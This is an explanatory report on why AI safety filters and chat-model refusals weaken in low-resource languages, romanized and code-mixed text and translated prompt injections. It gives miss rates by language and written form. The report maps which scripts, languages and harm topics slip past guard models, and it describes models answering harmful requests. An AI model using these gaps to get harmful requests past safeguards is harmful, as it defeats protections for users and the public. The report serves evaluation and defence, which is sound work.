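A Stanford University study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found a result that Migone's metric could not have detected. It compared unsafe answers in all languages without first selecting requests that models had answered safely in English. The study used MultiJail, a test set by Deng and colleagues with 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. It tested 16 chat models from five developers, most of them at several randomness settings,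 for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

The raw share of unsafe answers mixes several causes. A model may be careless in general or weak in one language, and a prompt may be hard to refuse in any language or only in one. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues adapted item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* is:

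P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | The model's general tendency to answer safely |
| δⱼL | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| βᵢ | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γL | How much harder the language makes all prompts, for all models |
| τᵢL | Any extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language |
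| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The first bracket is the model's ability and the second is the difficulty of the task. If the two are equal, the model answers safely half the time. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

In an invented example with α = 2, θ = 1 and β = 0, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. In a language that makes every prompt slightly harder (γ = 0.3), it falls to 80%. If this model is also weaker in that language than most models (δ = −0.2), it falls to 73%. If the prompt itself is unusually difficult in that language (τ = 0.5), it falls to 50%. A developer who saw only the drop from 88% to 50% would not know whether to improve the model's safety training in the language or to look for a fault in one translated prompt.

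English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali, Grok's safest language. GPT models often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Most of the 22 configurations are the same few models with different settings, so they are not independent. With one configuration per model, English was worst for 6 of 16, almost the same share. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, where English was also worst for 22 of 53 configurations. These 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than the original 22, so whether a developer's models do worst in English depends partly on the prompts.

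A model might appear safer in Bengali because it did not understand the request. The researchers checked Grok's answers and found signs of this in only 2.2% of them. After they corrected for it, the English rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points above the rate in every low-resource language. They also read 300 prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and confirmed that the English answers gave detailed help where the others were brief refusals. They do not know why. Prompts first written in English may lose some of their force in translation, but the XSafety result makes it unlikely that faults in MultiJail's translations alone explain the difference.

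This undermines the general claim that fewer resources mean less safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that studies consistently find significantly greater vulnerability in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues' data support that for GPT models and contradict it for Grok. Results for open models in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) are similarly mixed. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against four of these models in selected languages.

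| Language | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B | Apertus-70B | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Dutch | 1.2% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| Estonian | 0.8% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Chinese | 12.2% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| Bengali | 6.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Albanian | 5.1% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 0.6% |
| Amharic | 5.0% | 3.9% | 9.0% | 0.9% |

Llama-70B failed about 15 times as often in English as in Estonian, while Olmo-32B failed more than four times as often in Albanian as in English. gpt-oss failed less than 1% of the time in every language shown. Chinese has far more training text than Estonian, yet three of the four models did at most slightly better in Chinese than in Estonian. The Amharic figures are less reliable, particularly for Apertus-70B, which produced repetitive text on most Amharic prompts.

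In the Stanford study, models answered the same prompt less consistently in low-resource languages, sometimes safely and sometimes unsafely, so a test with one attempt per prompt measures these languages poorly. Prompt-specific gaps (τ) were also more common in these languages. Among prompts other than the 40 that fixed the scale, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had a gap larger than the language's general effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

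The largest gaps tended to involve theft, property crime and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Zhang and colleagues connect the pattern with earlier work by Peng and Søgaard, who found that language models' vectors match less closely across languages for physical concepts than for abstract ones. The Stanford study did not test filters, but if filters inherit the same mismatch, they should also miss translated requests more often when they involve the more physical kinds of harm.

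### The same misinformation requests in eight languages

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on 669,280 requests to write articles presenting false claims as fact. The requests came from 440 templates based on real-world false claims from eight regions. The researchers translated the templates by hand and filled them with the names of countries, cities, politicians and other entities, producing 83,660 matching requests in each language. The table shows the percentage each filter flagged, sorted by the newest filter's results.

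| Language | Llama Guard 3 (newest) | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 1 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 46.7% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| English | 42.6% | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| Nepali | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| French | 37.8% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| Turkish | 33.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Farsi | 31.9% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Igbo | 9.1% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The newest filter missed 57% of requests in English and 91% in Igbo, if every request counts as harmful, as Khan and colleagues intended. The English rate is high partly because many of the requests fit none of the filter's harm categories. One template, for example, concerns a false claim about a falling number of full-time jobs. That mismatch is the same in all eight languages, so it cannot explain why the filter misses so many more requests in Igbo than in the others. Poor translation is also unlikely to explain it, since native speakers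 wrote the Igbo templates and outside speakers judged 98.6% of a sample of translated names correct.

Khan and colleagues attribute most of the newest filter's improvement to a category for defamation that the older filters lacked. The share of requests flagged rose by 36.5 percentage points in English and 38.2 in Nepali, but by only 6.7 in Igbo. This fits the explanation that a filter's boundary carries over only to languages the underlying model represents well. Nepali shares its script and many words with Hindi, which has much more text online, while Igbo has no close relative with a comparable amount. Khan and colleagues suggest that limited training data caused the smaller increase in Igbo, but they did not test this.

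In the rest of the table, flag rates do not follow the number of speakers or the amount of text in each language. The newest filter flagged more requests in Urdu than in English, and more in Nepali than in French. These higher rates are not necessarily better. The test had no harmless requests, so the high rate in Urdu could reflect a bias against its script. For the same reason, the low rate in Igbo could come from lower scores for all Igbo text or from a failure to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The large number of requests adds little certainty on this point, because filling one template with many names mostly repeats the same test.

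Khan and colleagues also measured how often chat models refused the requests, and refusal rates varied across languages differently from the filter's detection rates. Llama 3.3 70B complied with more than 97% of the requests for false articles in Nepali, a language in which the newest Llama Guard flagged nearly as many requests as in English. GPT-4o complied unusually rarely in Igbo, where the filter missed the most requests. An operator who tested only the chat model would have expected the filter to be weakest in the wrong language.

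### Prompt injections in web pages

Filters also screen text that a user never sees. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pages with injections, most of them observed on real websites, and paired each with a copy with the injection removed. On the 9,175 test pairs, their own small filter had an F1 of 98.3 and a false positive rate of 1.35% when it read the pages' HTML code. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models they prompted for the same task, had an F1 of 91.6 and a false positive rate of 14.3%.

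These results are almost entirely about English. Of the 9,175 test injections, 8,350 (91%) contain English, so a filter that caught all of those and missed every other injection would still have a miss rate of only 9%. Chen and colleagues give the number of injections in each language but no detection rates by language, and for many languages the test set is too small to support one. If a filter catches all *n* injections in a language, the highest true miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is:

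1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Language of the injection | Injections in the test set | Highest plausible miss rate if the filter caught all of them |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8,350 | 0.04% |
| Spanish | 314 | 0.9% |
| French | 158 | 1.9% |
| Russian | 123 | 2.4% |
| Chinese | 73 | 4.0% |
| Arabic | 16 | 17% |
| Hindi | 4 | 53% |
| Bengali | 0 | Unknown |
| Swahili | 0 | Unknown |

Even a perfect result on the four Hindi injections would be compatible with a filter that misses half of all Hindi injections.

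Attackers may prefer English. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. But the way Chen and colleagues built the collection could also have excluded injections in other languages. They included a page only if a classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had flagged it and at least four of six votes by three language models confirmed an injection. An injection in a language that these systems handle poorly would have been left out of the collection, so it would never have been counted as a miss.

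The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that detection on an earlier version of the benchmark fell to 76% for multilingual attacks, and attributes the drop to models that focus too heavily on English trigger words. The figure combines several languages, so it does not show which ones caused the drop. BrowseSafe++ has only 35 test injections in the corresponding category.

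### How far general ability has caught up

Chat models' general ability outside English has improved much more evenly than filter coverage. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* gives results on Global-MMLU, a set of knowledge questions translated into 42 languages. For four of these languages, the table shows how far each of four Claude models scores below its own English result, as a percentage of that result.

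| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 13.0% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores only 1.5% lower on knowledge questions in Yoruba than in English. The scores exclude questions that Anthropic's safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, which made up at most 1.7% of the total for any score. By contrast, the newest Llama Guard in Khan and colleagues' test flagged 79% fewer requests in Igbo than in English. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different tasks and Anthropic's table does not include Igbo. Answering knowledge questions in Yoruba also does not prove that a model can judge harm in Yoruba.

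The smaller Claude models lose more. Haiku 5.5's loss in Yoruba is 13%, nearly nine times Fable 5.2's. Filters have to be fast and cheap to run, so developers usually build them on small models. The newest Llama Guard in Khan and colleagues' test has 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues' filter has 0.8 billion. A frontier chat model may therefore understand a Yoruba request much better than its filter does.

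A harmful request that gets past the filter can do more damage when the chat model understands the language well. When chat models understood little Yoruba, they often gave muddled or irrelevant answers to such requests, which limited the damage. A model that works almost as well in Yoruba as in English can give a useful answer, unless it refuses or an output filter blocks the answer.

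## Why romanized and mixed-language requests are missed

A filter can catch a harmful request in Bangla script but miss the same request in Latin letters, perhaps because its training data included few harmful examples in that form. In a test on Bangla requests, mixing languages raised miss rates much less than romanization did.

### An everyday way of writing

Most people who romanize their language are not trying to evade a filter. Hundreds of millions of Indians type in Latin letters when they use digital services, according to *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026). *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined about 133,000 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian maternal health organization. Users had romanized more than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones. In the sample of 3,153 messages that the researchers then tested, the share was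 lower for Kannada (45%) and Marathi (39%).

Mixing languages is just as ordinary. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share who preferred Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. An operator therefore can't treat Hindi in Latin letters as suspicious in itself. A filter that did so would block most of the Hindi messages on a service like the health organization's.

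### Different tokens for the same sentence

Because a tokenizer works on characters, not meaning, a Hindi question about tomorrow's weather produces different token sequences in Devanagari and Latin letters, with no tokens in common except perhaps the question mark. A model can learn only through training that the two sequences mean the same thing. If it has learned this poorly, romanizing a harmful request can lower its score below the filter's threshold, as translating it can.

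Irregular spelling makes romanized words harder for a model to learn. *IndoNLP 2025* (2025), which describes a competition to convert romanized text back into South Asian scripts, notes that writers freely omit or swap vowels. One word can therefore reach the model as several different token sequences, each appearing in only some of the word's training examples. A single romanized form can also stand for several different words.

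Token counts are a poor guide to how well a model handles romanized text. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer extended to handle eight Indian languages, which needs 2.1 tokens per word for Bangla in its own script and 3.4 for romanized Bangla. For Tamil, the figures are 2.3 and 6.0. With tokenizers that lack such an extension, romanized text can need fewer tokens than native script. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, the model from which Meta made Llama Guard 3, uses 1.25 tokens per character for Bangla script and 0.40 for romanized Bangla. The models in that study still did worse on romanized text, so what a model has learned about the tokens evidently matters more than how many there are.

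### What Unicode normalization can repair

Computers store text as numeric codes defined by the Unicode standard, and some characters have more than one possible code sequence. Ç can be a single code or the code for C followed by the code for a cedilla. The two look identical on screen, but a tokenizer may treat them differently. Normalization replaces such variants with one agreed form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four:

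| Form | What it merges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | Different encodings of the same character, combined into one code where possible | C + cedilla becomes Ç |
| NFD | The same variants, split into separate codes | Ç becomes C + cedilla |
| NFKC | Also variants in width, style or position, then combined as in NFC | The single character ﬁ becomes f and i |
| NFKD | The same as NFKC, but split as in NFD | ¼ becomes 1, a fraction slash and 4 |

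NFKC and NFKD lose information. For example, NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, which changes the number. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ recommends NFC for general text, and the Unicode standard warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly.

Normalization makes a filter's input consistent within a script, which is useful for Bangla or Arabic text that different devices have encoded differently. It doesn't change ordinary romanized text such as "Kal mausam kaisa rahega?", because all four normalization forms leave basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation as they are. Raj and colleagues applied NFKC when they built their tokenizer, but romanized text still needed 1.84 times as many tokens per word as native script, averaged over the eight languages.

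### Converting text back to its usual script

A second defence is to convert romanized text back to its usual script before it reaches the filter. Fixed rules do this badly. In *5-Dialects-BN*, rule-based conversion of romanized Bangla got 14% to 21% of characters wrong and reproduced the original exactly in only 2% to 14% of cases. Models did no better on the converted text than on the romanized text. The paper concludes that romanization destroys information. This is true at the level of single letters, because several Bangla letters can share one Latin spelling.

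However, context can restore much of the information lost in romanization. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the romanized health messages and then asked two models to sort them into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three categories, weighted by category size.

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
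| Originally in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, then translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanized, then converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Conversion closed nearly the whole gap for Qwen3-80B and more than closed it for GPT-4o. The two studies differ in languages and tasks, but the contrast suggests that fixed rules fail mainly because they ignore the surrounding words.

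A model's overall score can improve even as it misses more emergencies, the closest equivalent here to harmful requests that a filter misses. In another experiment by Khullar and colleagues, the model rewrote every message in clean native script and reasoned step by step before choosing a category. GPT-4o's overall score on romanized messages rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to the conversion, but the reasoning step may be partly responsible, since the share also fell for messages already in native script, from 60.6% to 53.9%. When the model used this procedure only for messages it had first labelled as having too little information, it caught 69.3% of the romanized emergencies.

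Code-mixed text is also hard to convert because the converter must identify which words to leave unchanged. "Main" is an English word and also a common spelling of the Hindi for "I", and "the" can be the Hindi for "were". If the converter misidentifies a word, the filter receives a sentence with the wrong words in it.

### Filters on the same Bangla requests in three forms

The most direct evidence on filters comes from Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*. They collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six existing sources and put each into Bangla script, romanized Bangla and a code-mixed version. They also trained their own filter, called BanglaShield. Of the 2,049 test prompts, 698 are safe and 1,351 are offensive, harmful or severe. Every prompt appears in all three forms, so differences in content can't explain differences between the columns below.

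| Filter | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, code-mixed | Miss rate, romanized | False positives, Bangla script | False positives, code-mixed | False positives, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

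Romanization nearly doubled PolyGuard's miss rate and more than doubled that of IndicGuard, a filter for ten Indian languages. PolyGuard did well in Bangla script for a filter whose 17 languages don't include Bangla. Its training in other languages, perhaps mainly Hindi, evidently helped it with Bangla script but much less with Bangla in Latin letters.

Romanization made Llama Guard 3 stricter but worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. When Bangla prompts were romanized, the share of unsafe prompts it missed fell from 57.3% to 51.8%, but the share of harmless prompts it blocked rose from 1.0% to 19.8%.

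The miss rates include 314 prompts that are insulting or discriminatory but ask for no harmful help. Many operators would let these through. On the 499 severe prompts alone, such as requests for dangerous help, the filters miss less, but romanization has a larger proportional effect on two of them:

| Filter | Severe prompts missed, Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 36.5% | 40.7% | 36.9% |
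| PolyGuard-Qwen | 16.2% | 18.6% | 44.5% |
| IndicGuard | 16.4% | 18.4% | 51.5% |

Llama Guard 3 caught no more of the severe prompts after romanization. Its lower overall miss rate came from the two milder groups.

Large chat models did not make better filters. Kabir and colleagues asked six of them to classify the prompts, and the models labelled an average of 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanized form. Cohere's Command A+ labelled 87.8% of the romanized unsafe prompts as safe. Google's Gemma 4 31B had similar miss rates, at 47.4% in Bangla script and 49.1% in romanized form.

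Code-mixing raised the three filters' miss rates by only two to three percentage points. The researchers replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu translations, each in its own script, so most of each sentence stayed in Bangla script, which the filters could still read. The small effect is weak evidence about the mixture of Bangla and English that many people type entirely in Latin letters, which would combine code-mixing with romanization. The replacement also ignored grammar, so no speaker would write some of the mixed sentences.

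### Training on one form or on all three

Kabir and colleagues built BanglaShield from MuRIL, a small language model (237 million parameters) for Indian languages. To see whether safety training in one written form carries over to the others, they trained a separate version on each of three forms and tested every version on all three. They scored the versions by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels (safe, offensive, harmful and severe).

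| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

A filter trained only on Bangla script scores 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on the same prompts in romanized form. The drop is almost as large when the filter is trained on romanized text and tested on Bangla script. The filter is built on MuRIL, whose original training included pairs of texts in native and Latin script. That should have helped it connect the two, but it wasn't enough for the filter to apply safety labels learned in one script to the other. Training on all three forms raised the romanized score to 84.4 without lowering the score on Bangla script.

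BanglaShield's score of 84.4 is probably higher than it would achieve on real messages. A translation model romanized both the training and the test prompts, and nobody checked its output by hand. Its spelling is likely to be more regular than that of people typing on phones, so BanglaShield may have learned that model's spelling patterns. It is harder to guess whether the machine spelling raised or lowered the existing filters' scores. They may find it easier to classify than real messages, or harder because it differs from the romanized text in their training data.

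BanglaShield missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form, but its training and test prompts came from the same six sources. Four of these sources, which supplied 62% of the test prompts, each contain only safe or only unsafe prompts, so a filter trained on them can do well by recognizing a source's style instead of harm. The researchers also assigned labels by rule from each source's categories and did not review individual prompts.

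False positives are the weakest part of the test. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are customer complaints that the researchers made by inserting negative product reviews into fixed templates. These resemble harmful requests so little that almost any filter should pass them, and BanglaShield blocked none of them in any form. Its miss rate and its F1 score for safe prompts imply that it blocked about 17 of the other 122 safe prompts in Bangla script and about 23 in romanized form. Its false positive rate on those 122 is about 14% in Bangla script and 19% in romanized form, compared with 2.4% and 3.3% on the full set. The low false positive rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard may also depend on the complaints, but Kabir and colleagues do not give those filters' results by source.

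### Urdu data that point the other way

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested five chat models as content moderators, and romanized Urdu seemed to cause them fewer problems than Urdu in its usual script. The models labelled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated them into English and labelled them again. Across five collections of posts, 15.9% to 31.6% of the labels changed after translation, depending on the model, and 2.4% to 9.9% changed from normal to hateful or offensive. For every model, the labels changed least in the two collections written in Latin letters, one of romanized Urdu and one of Urdu mixed with English.

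The researchers suggest that romanized Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. This is possible, but the comparison is weak because the study has only one collection for each of the two Latin-letter forms, and their posts differ from those in the Urdu-script collections. The mixed collection comes from a study of emotions, with its labels converted to harm labels. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since it counts as consistent if it misses a hateful post both before and after translation.

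Kara-Isitt and colleagues also tested chat models rather than guard models, so their results do not contradict those for PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Their results add to the evidence that Latin letters do not always weaken safety. Tuzhykov's commercial filter did better on Latin-letter Ukrainian than on English, and *IndicJR* found that attacks on chat models succeeded less often with romanized or mixed text when the models had to answer in a fixed format.

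### How often a missed refusal yields usable harm

Like Yoruba requests, romanized requests that pass a filter may get only muddled or irrelevant answers from the chat model. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how often this happens with ten open chat models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and no separate filter. Each model received the same 200 harmful requests in six written forms, and another language model sorted the 12,000 answers into four kinds. The six forms were Arabic and Hindi, each in its usual script and romanized, and English in ordinary and altered spelling. The Arabic requests were romanized by hand in the informal style that people use online, and the Hindi ones by fixed rules.

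| Written form | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Romanized Arabic | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Romanized Hindi | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| English in altered spelling | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Refusals fell from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in romanized Arabic, but on-topic answers did not increase. Most of the additional answers were off topic. A study that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report a success rate of about 75% for romanized Arabic, although only 5.0% of the answers addressed the request.

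Even on-topic answers were rarely dangerous. Some were safety warnings or vague generalities. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of the 12,000 answers, and the highest rate for any model in any rewritten form was 4.5%. Summed across models, 50 of the 6,000 answers to rewritten requests contained such content, compared with 66 of the 6,000 answers to requests in the usual form, so rewriting did not increase usable harm overall. The study limited answers to 96 tokens, which could cut off harmful detail, but in a smaller test with 256 tokens the rate stayed at or below 4.0%.

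The same may not hold for models that read romanized text better. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study, had the highest rate of specific harmful content in romanized Arabic, 4.0%, even though it refused 74% of the requests. Bin Safi warns that frontier models, which the study did not test, may behave differently.

Kabir and colleagues' results support this warning. Without a filter, the six chat models they tested complied with harmful and severe requests about as often in romanized form (34.0%) as in Bangla script (35.8%). Command A+'s rate fell from 32.0% in Bangla script to 17.8% in romanized form, apparently because it often failed to understand the romanized text, while GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 44.2% to 53.0%. With PolyGuard as an input filter, GPT-4.1 mini complied with 20.3% of the requests in Bangla script and 32.4% in romanized form, compared with 17.4% and 33.8% with IndicGuard.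 Compliance is a looser standard than the specific harmful content Bin Safi measured, and the two judging models agreed on whether an answer complied in only 48.2% of cases, with a third model deciding the rest.

### Decoding the text before answering

The models in Bin Safi's study could often identify what a romanized request meant, even when they gave an off-topic answer. In one test, they chose the meaning from four similar options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-4B chose correctly for 78.5% of the romanized Arabic requests, or 56.5% when the options were in English. Yet it refused only 5% of such requests. Bin Safi concludes that the models can recover the meaning when asked but do not use it in ordinary conversation. *Minionese*, a study of 18 languages, likewise concludes that the refusal mechanism remains intact but is not triggered.

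Khullar and colleagues found a similar division in their health messages, though it depended on the language. When Qwen3-32B misclassified romanized versions of a standard set of medical prompts, its written reasoning showed adequate understanding in 91.8% of the Hindi cases but only 30.9% of the Telugu cases.

If the models can recover the meaning, they should refuse more often when asked to recover it first. Bin Safi had five models convert each request to its usual written form and then answer their own conversions. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and written form, and the best result closed 79% of the gap. The table averages the published results over the five models, with 50 requests for each.

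| Requests | Refused as rewritten | Refused after the model's own decoding | Refused in the usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanized Hindi | 33.2% | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| English in altered spelling | 51.2% | 58.8% | 98.8% |
| Romanized Arabic | 21.6% | 24.4% | 93.2% |

Decoding doubled refusals for romanized Hindi, which followed fixed rules that the models reversed accurately. It hardly helped with romanized Arabic, the only one of the two forms tested that people commonly type. The models often decoded the Arabic wrongly, sometimes turning a harmful word into a harmless one, and then answered the harmless version. Specific harmful content therefore stayed at or below 2% in the decoded Arabic tests.

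If a small, separate filter misread a harmful request in romanized Arabic as harmless, it would let the original through, and a chat model that read romanized Arabic better could still answer it.

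## How far the measured gaps can be trusted

Most of the tests described so far started from English requests. Researchers translated the requests, usually by machine, and copied the English labels onto the translations. When a chat model answered the requests, another language model usually graded the answers. Each step can go wrong more often in one language than in another, so a test may show a false gap or hide a real one.

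### What translation does to a request

If a translation makes a harmful request harmless, a filter that correctly lets it through is scored as having missed it. The risk is greater when the translator is a chat model with its own safety training. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks (published test sets), including SafetyBench, which has questions in Chinese and English. SafetyBench's developers switched from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. They still dropped a category on sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers to political questions differed systematically.

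Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English test sets into 11 languages, mainly with GPT-5-mini. They logged failures for two of the sets, where 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed the first checks. In a pilot, failures included refusals, broken formatting and missing messages. Repairs left only four unresolved, but dropping all 978 instead could have meant testing each language on a different selection of requests. Across all seven sets, another 274 translations (1.2%) passed the checks although they were still in English. Such items make a filter look more consistent across languages than it is.

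The researchers used the language model Gemma 3 12B to estimate, in two ways, how often translation changed a prompt's meaning. In the first, the model labelled each prompt as harmful or benign without access to its other versions. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign after translation, from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian. In the second, the model was given each translation alongside its source, and it rated only 0.3% as softened. The 6.7% figure is probably too high, because Gemma's labels differed from the original ones on 11.3% of the English prompts. The 0.3% figure is probably too low, because language models tend to judge translations leniently. The paper reports no results from bilingual people.

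Even the higher estimate is small compared with some of the gaps. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish, a difference of 28 percentage points. Softened translations could explain a few of those points.

Other translation systems have done much worse. Mustafa and Wu report that LinguaSafe, another test set, had errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones before rewriting by a language model and human refinement cut the rates to 12% and 3%. Al Sahili and colleagues' Bengali translations scored about as well as their translations into other languages, so error rates evidently depend heavily on the translator and on what counts as an error. In the Stanford study of 16 chat models, Zhang and colleagues traced extreme results to severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed.

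Automatic checks of translations can also fail in the languages where translation is weakest. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to verify that translated training requests kept their harmful intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that in an Amharic trial, the verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that a separate scoring method and manual review found accurate. The developers then switched off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

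### Wrong labels

HaloGuard's developers also reviewed 1,420 cases in which the filter disagreed with English benchmarks. They judged 731 (51.5%) to be benchmark mislabels, such as a request for a joke about men that was labeled harmful. They judged another 648 to be real errors by the filter and 41 to be ambiguous. They attributed 77% of the apparent misses to benchmark mislabels, but only 3% of the apparent false positives. With the mislabels corrected, the smaller filter's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

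The reviewers had made the filter themselves. They ruled against it on nearly all the false positives, so they were not simply excusing it, but they applied the same written policy they had trained it to follow. They also reviewed only the cases where the filter and the benchmark disagreed, and corrections to those cases can raise the filter's score but never lower it. If a benchmark labelled a harmless joke as harmful and the filter blocked it, the case was not reviewed and the mistaken block still counted as a success.

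Wrong labels distort comparisons between languages even when every language has the same ones. Let *e* be the share of supposedly harmful texts that are really harmless, *M* the filter's true miss rate and *F* its true false positive rate. Then:

Measured miss rate = (1 − *e*) × *M* + *e* × (1 − *F*)

The second term counts harmless texts that the filter correctly let through. In the invented example from the first section, the true miss rates were 5% in English and 40% in the smaller language, and the false positive rates were 2% and 20%. If 7% of the harmful labels are wrong, roughly what the HaloGuard review implies, the measured miss rates become 11.5% and 42.8%. The smaller language still looks much worse, but the ratio of the miss rates falls from 8 to 3.7. Overblocking also lowers the measured miss rate, because a filter that blocks more harmless text in a language also blocks more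 of the mislabelled items there.

Label quality can also differ between languages. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared hate-speech task in which the best system had an F1 score of 0.85 in Bodo, the language with the fewest resources, and 0.81 in English. Agreement among the people who labelled the posts was also much higher for Bodo (0.633) than for English (0.366), on a statistic where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Bodo posts were also easier to classify, so the higher score does not show that the systems understood Bodo better.

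### How the answers are graded

Tests of chat models also depend on judging whether an answer is harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same test, in which three models each received 50 harmful requests in low-resource languages. A method based on refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successful attacks (96.0%), a fine-tuned scoring model counted 94 (62.7%), and a third scorer counted 4 (2.7%). Translation ranked first among eight kinds of attack under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

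A different shortcut, counting every harmless answer as safe, hides failures because a model that cannot understand the request gets credit for caution. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found less harm from four small models in four lower-resource languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%). But when asked to summarize the harmful goal, the models succeeded for 99.2% of requests in English and only 10.0% to 48.4% in the other languages. An automated audit of their harmless answers in Igbo and Swahili classified 17.9% as refusals and 79.2% as evasions or failures to answer properly. In larger models, refusals were the largest category in every language.

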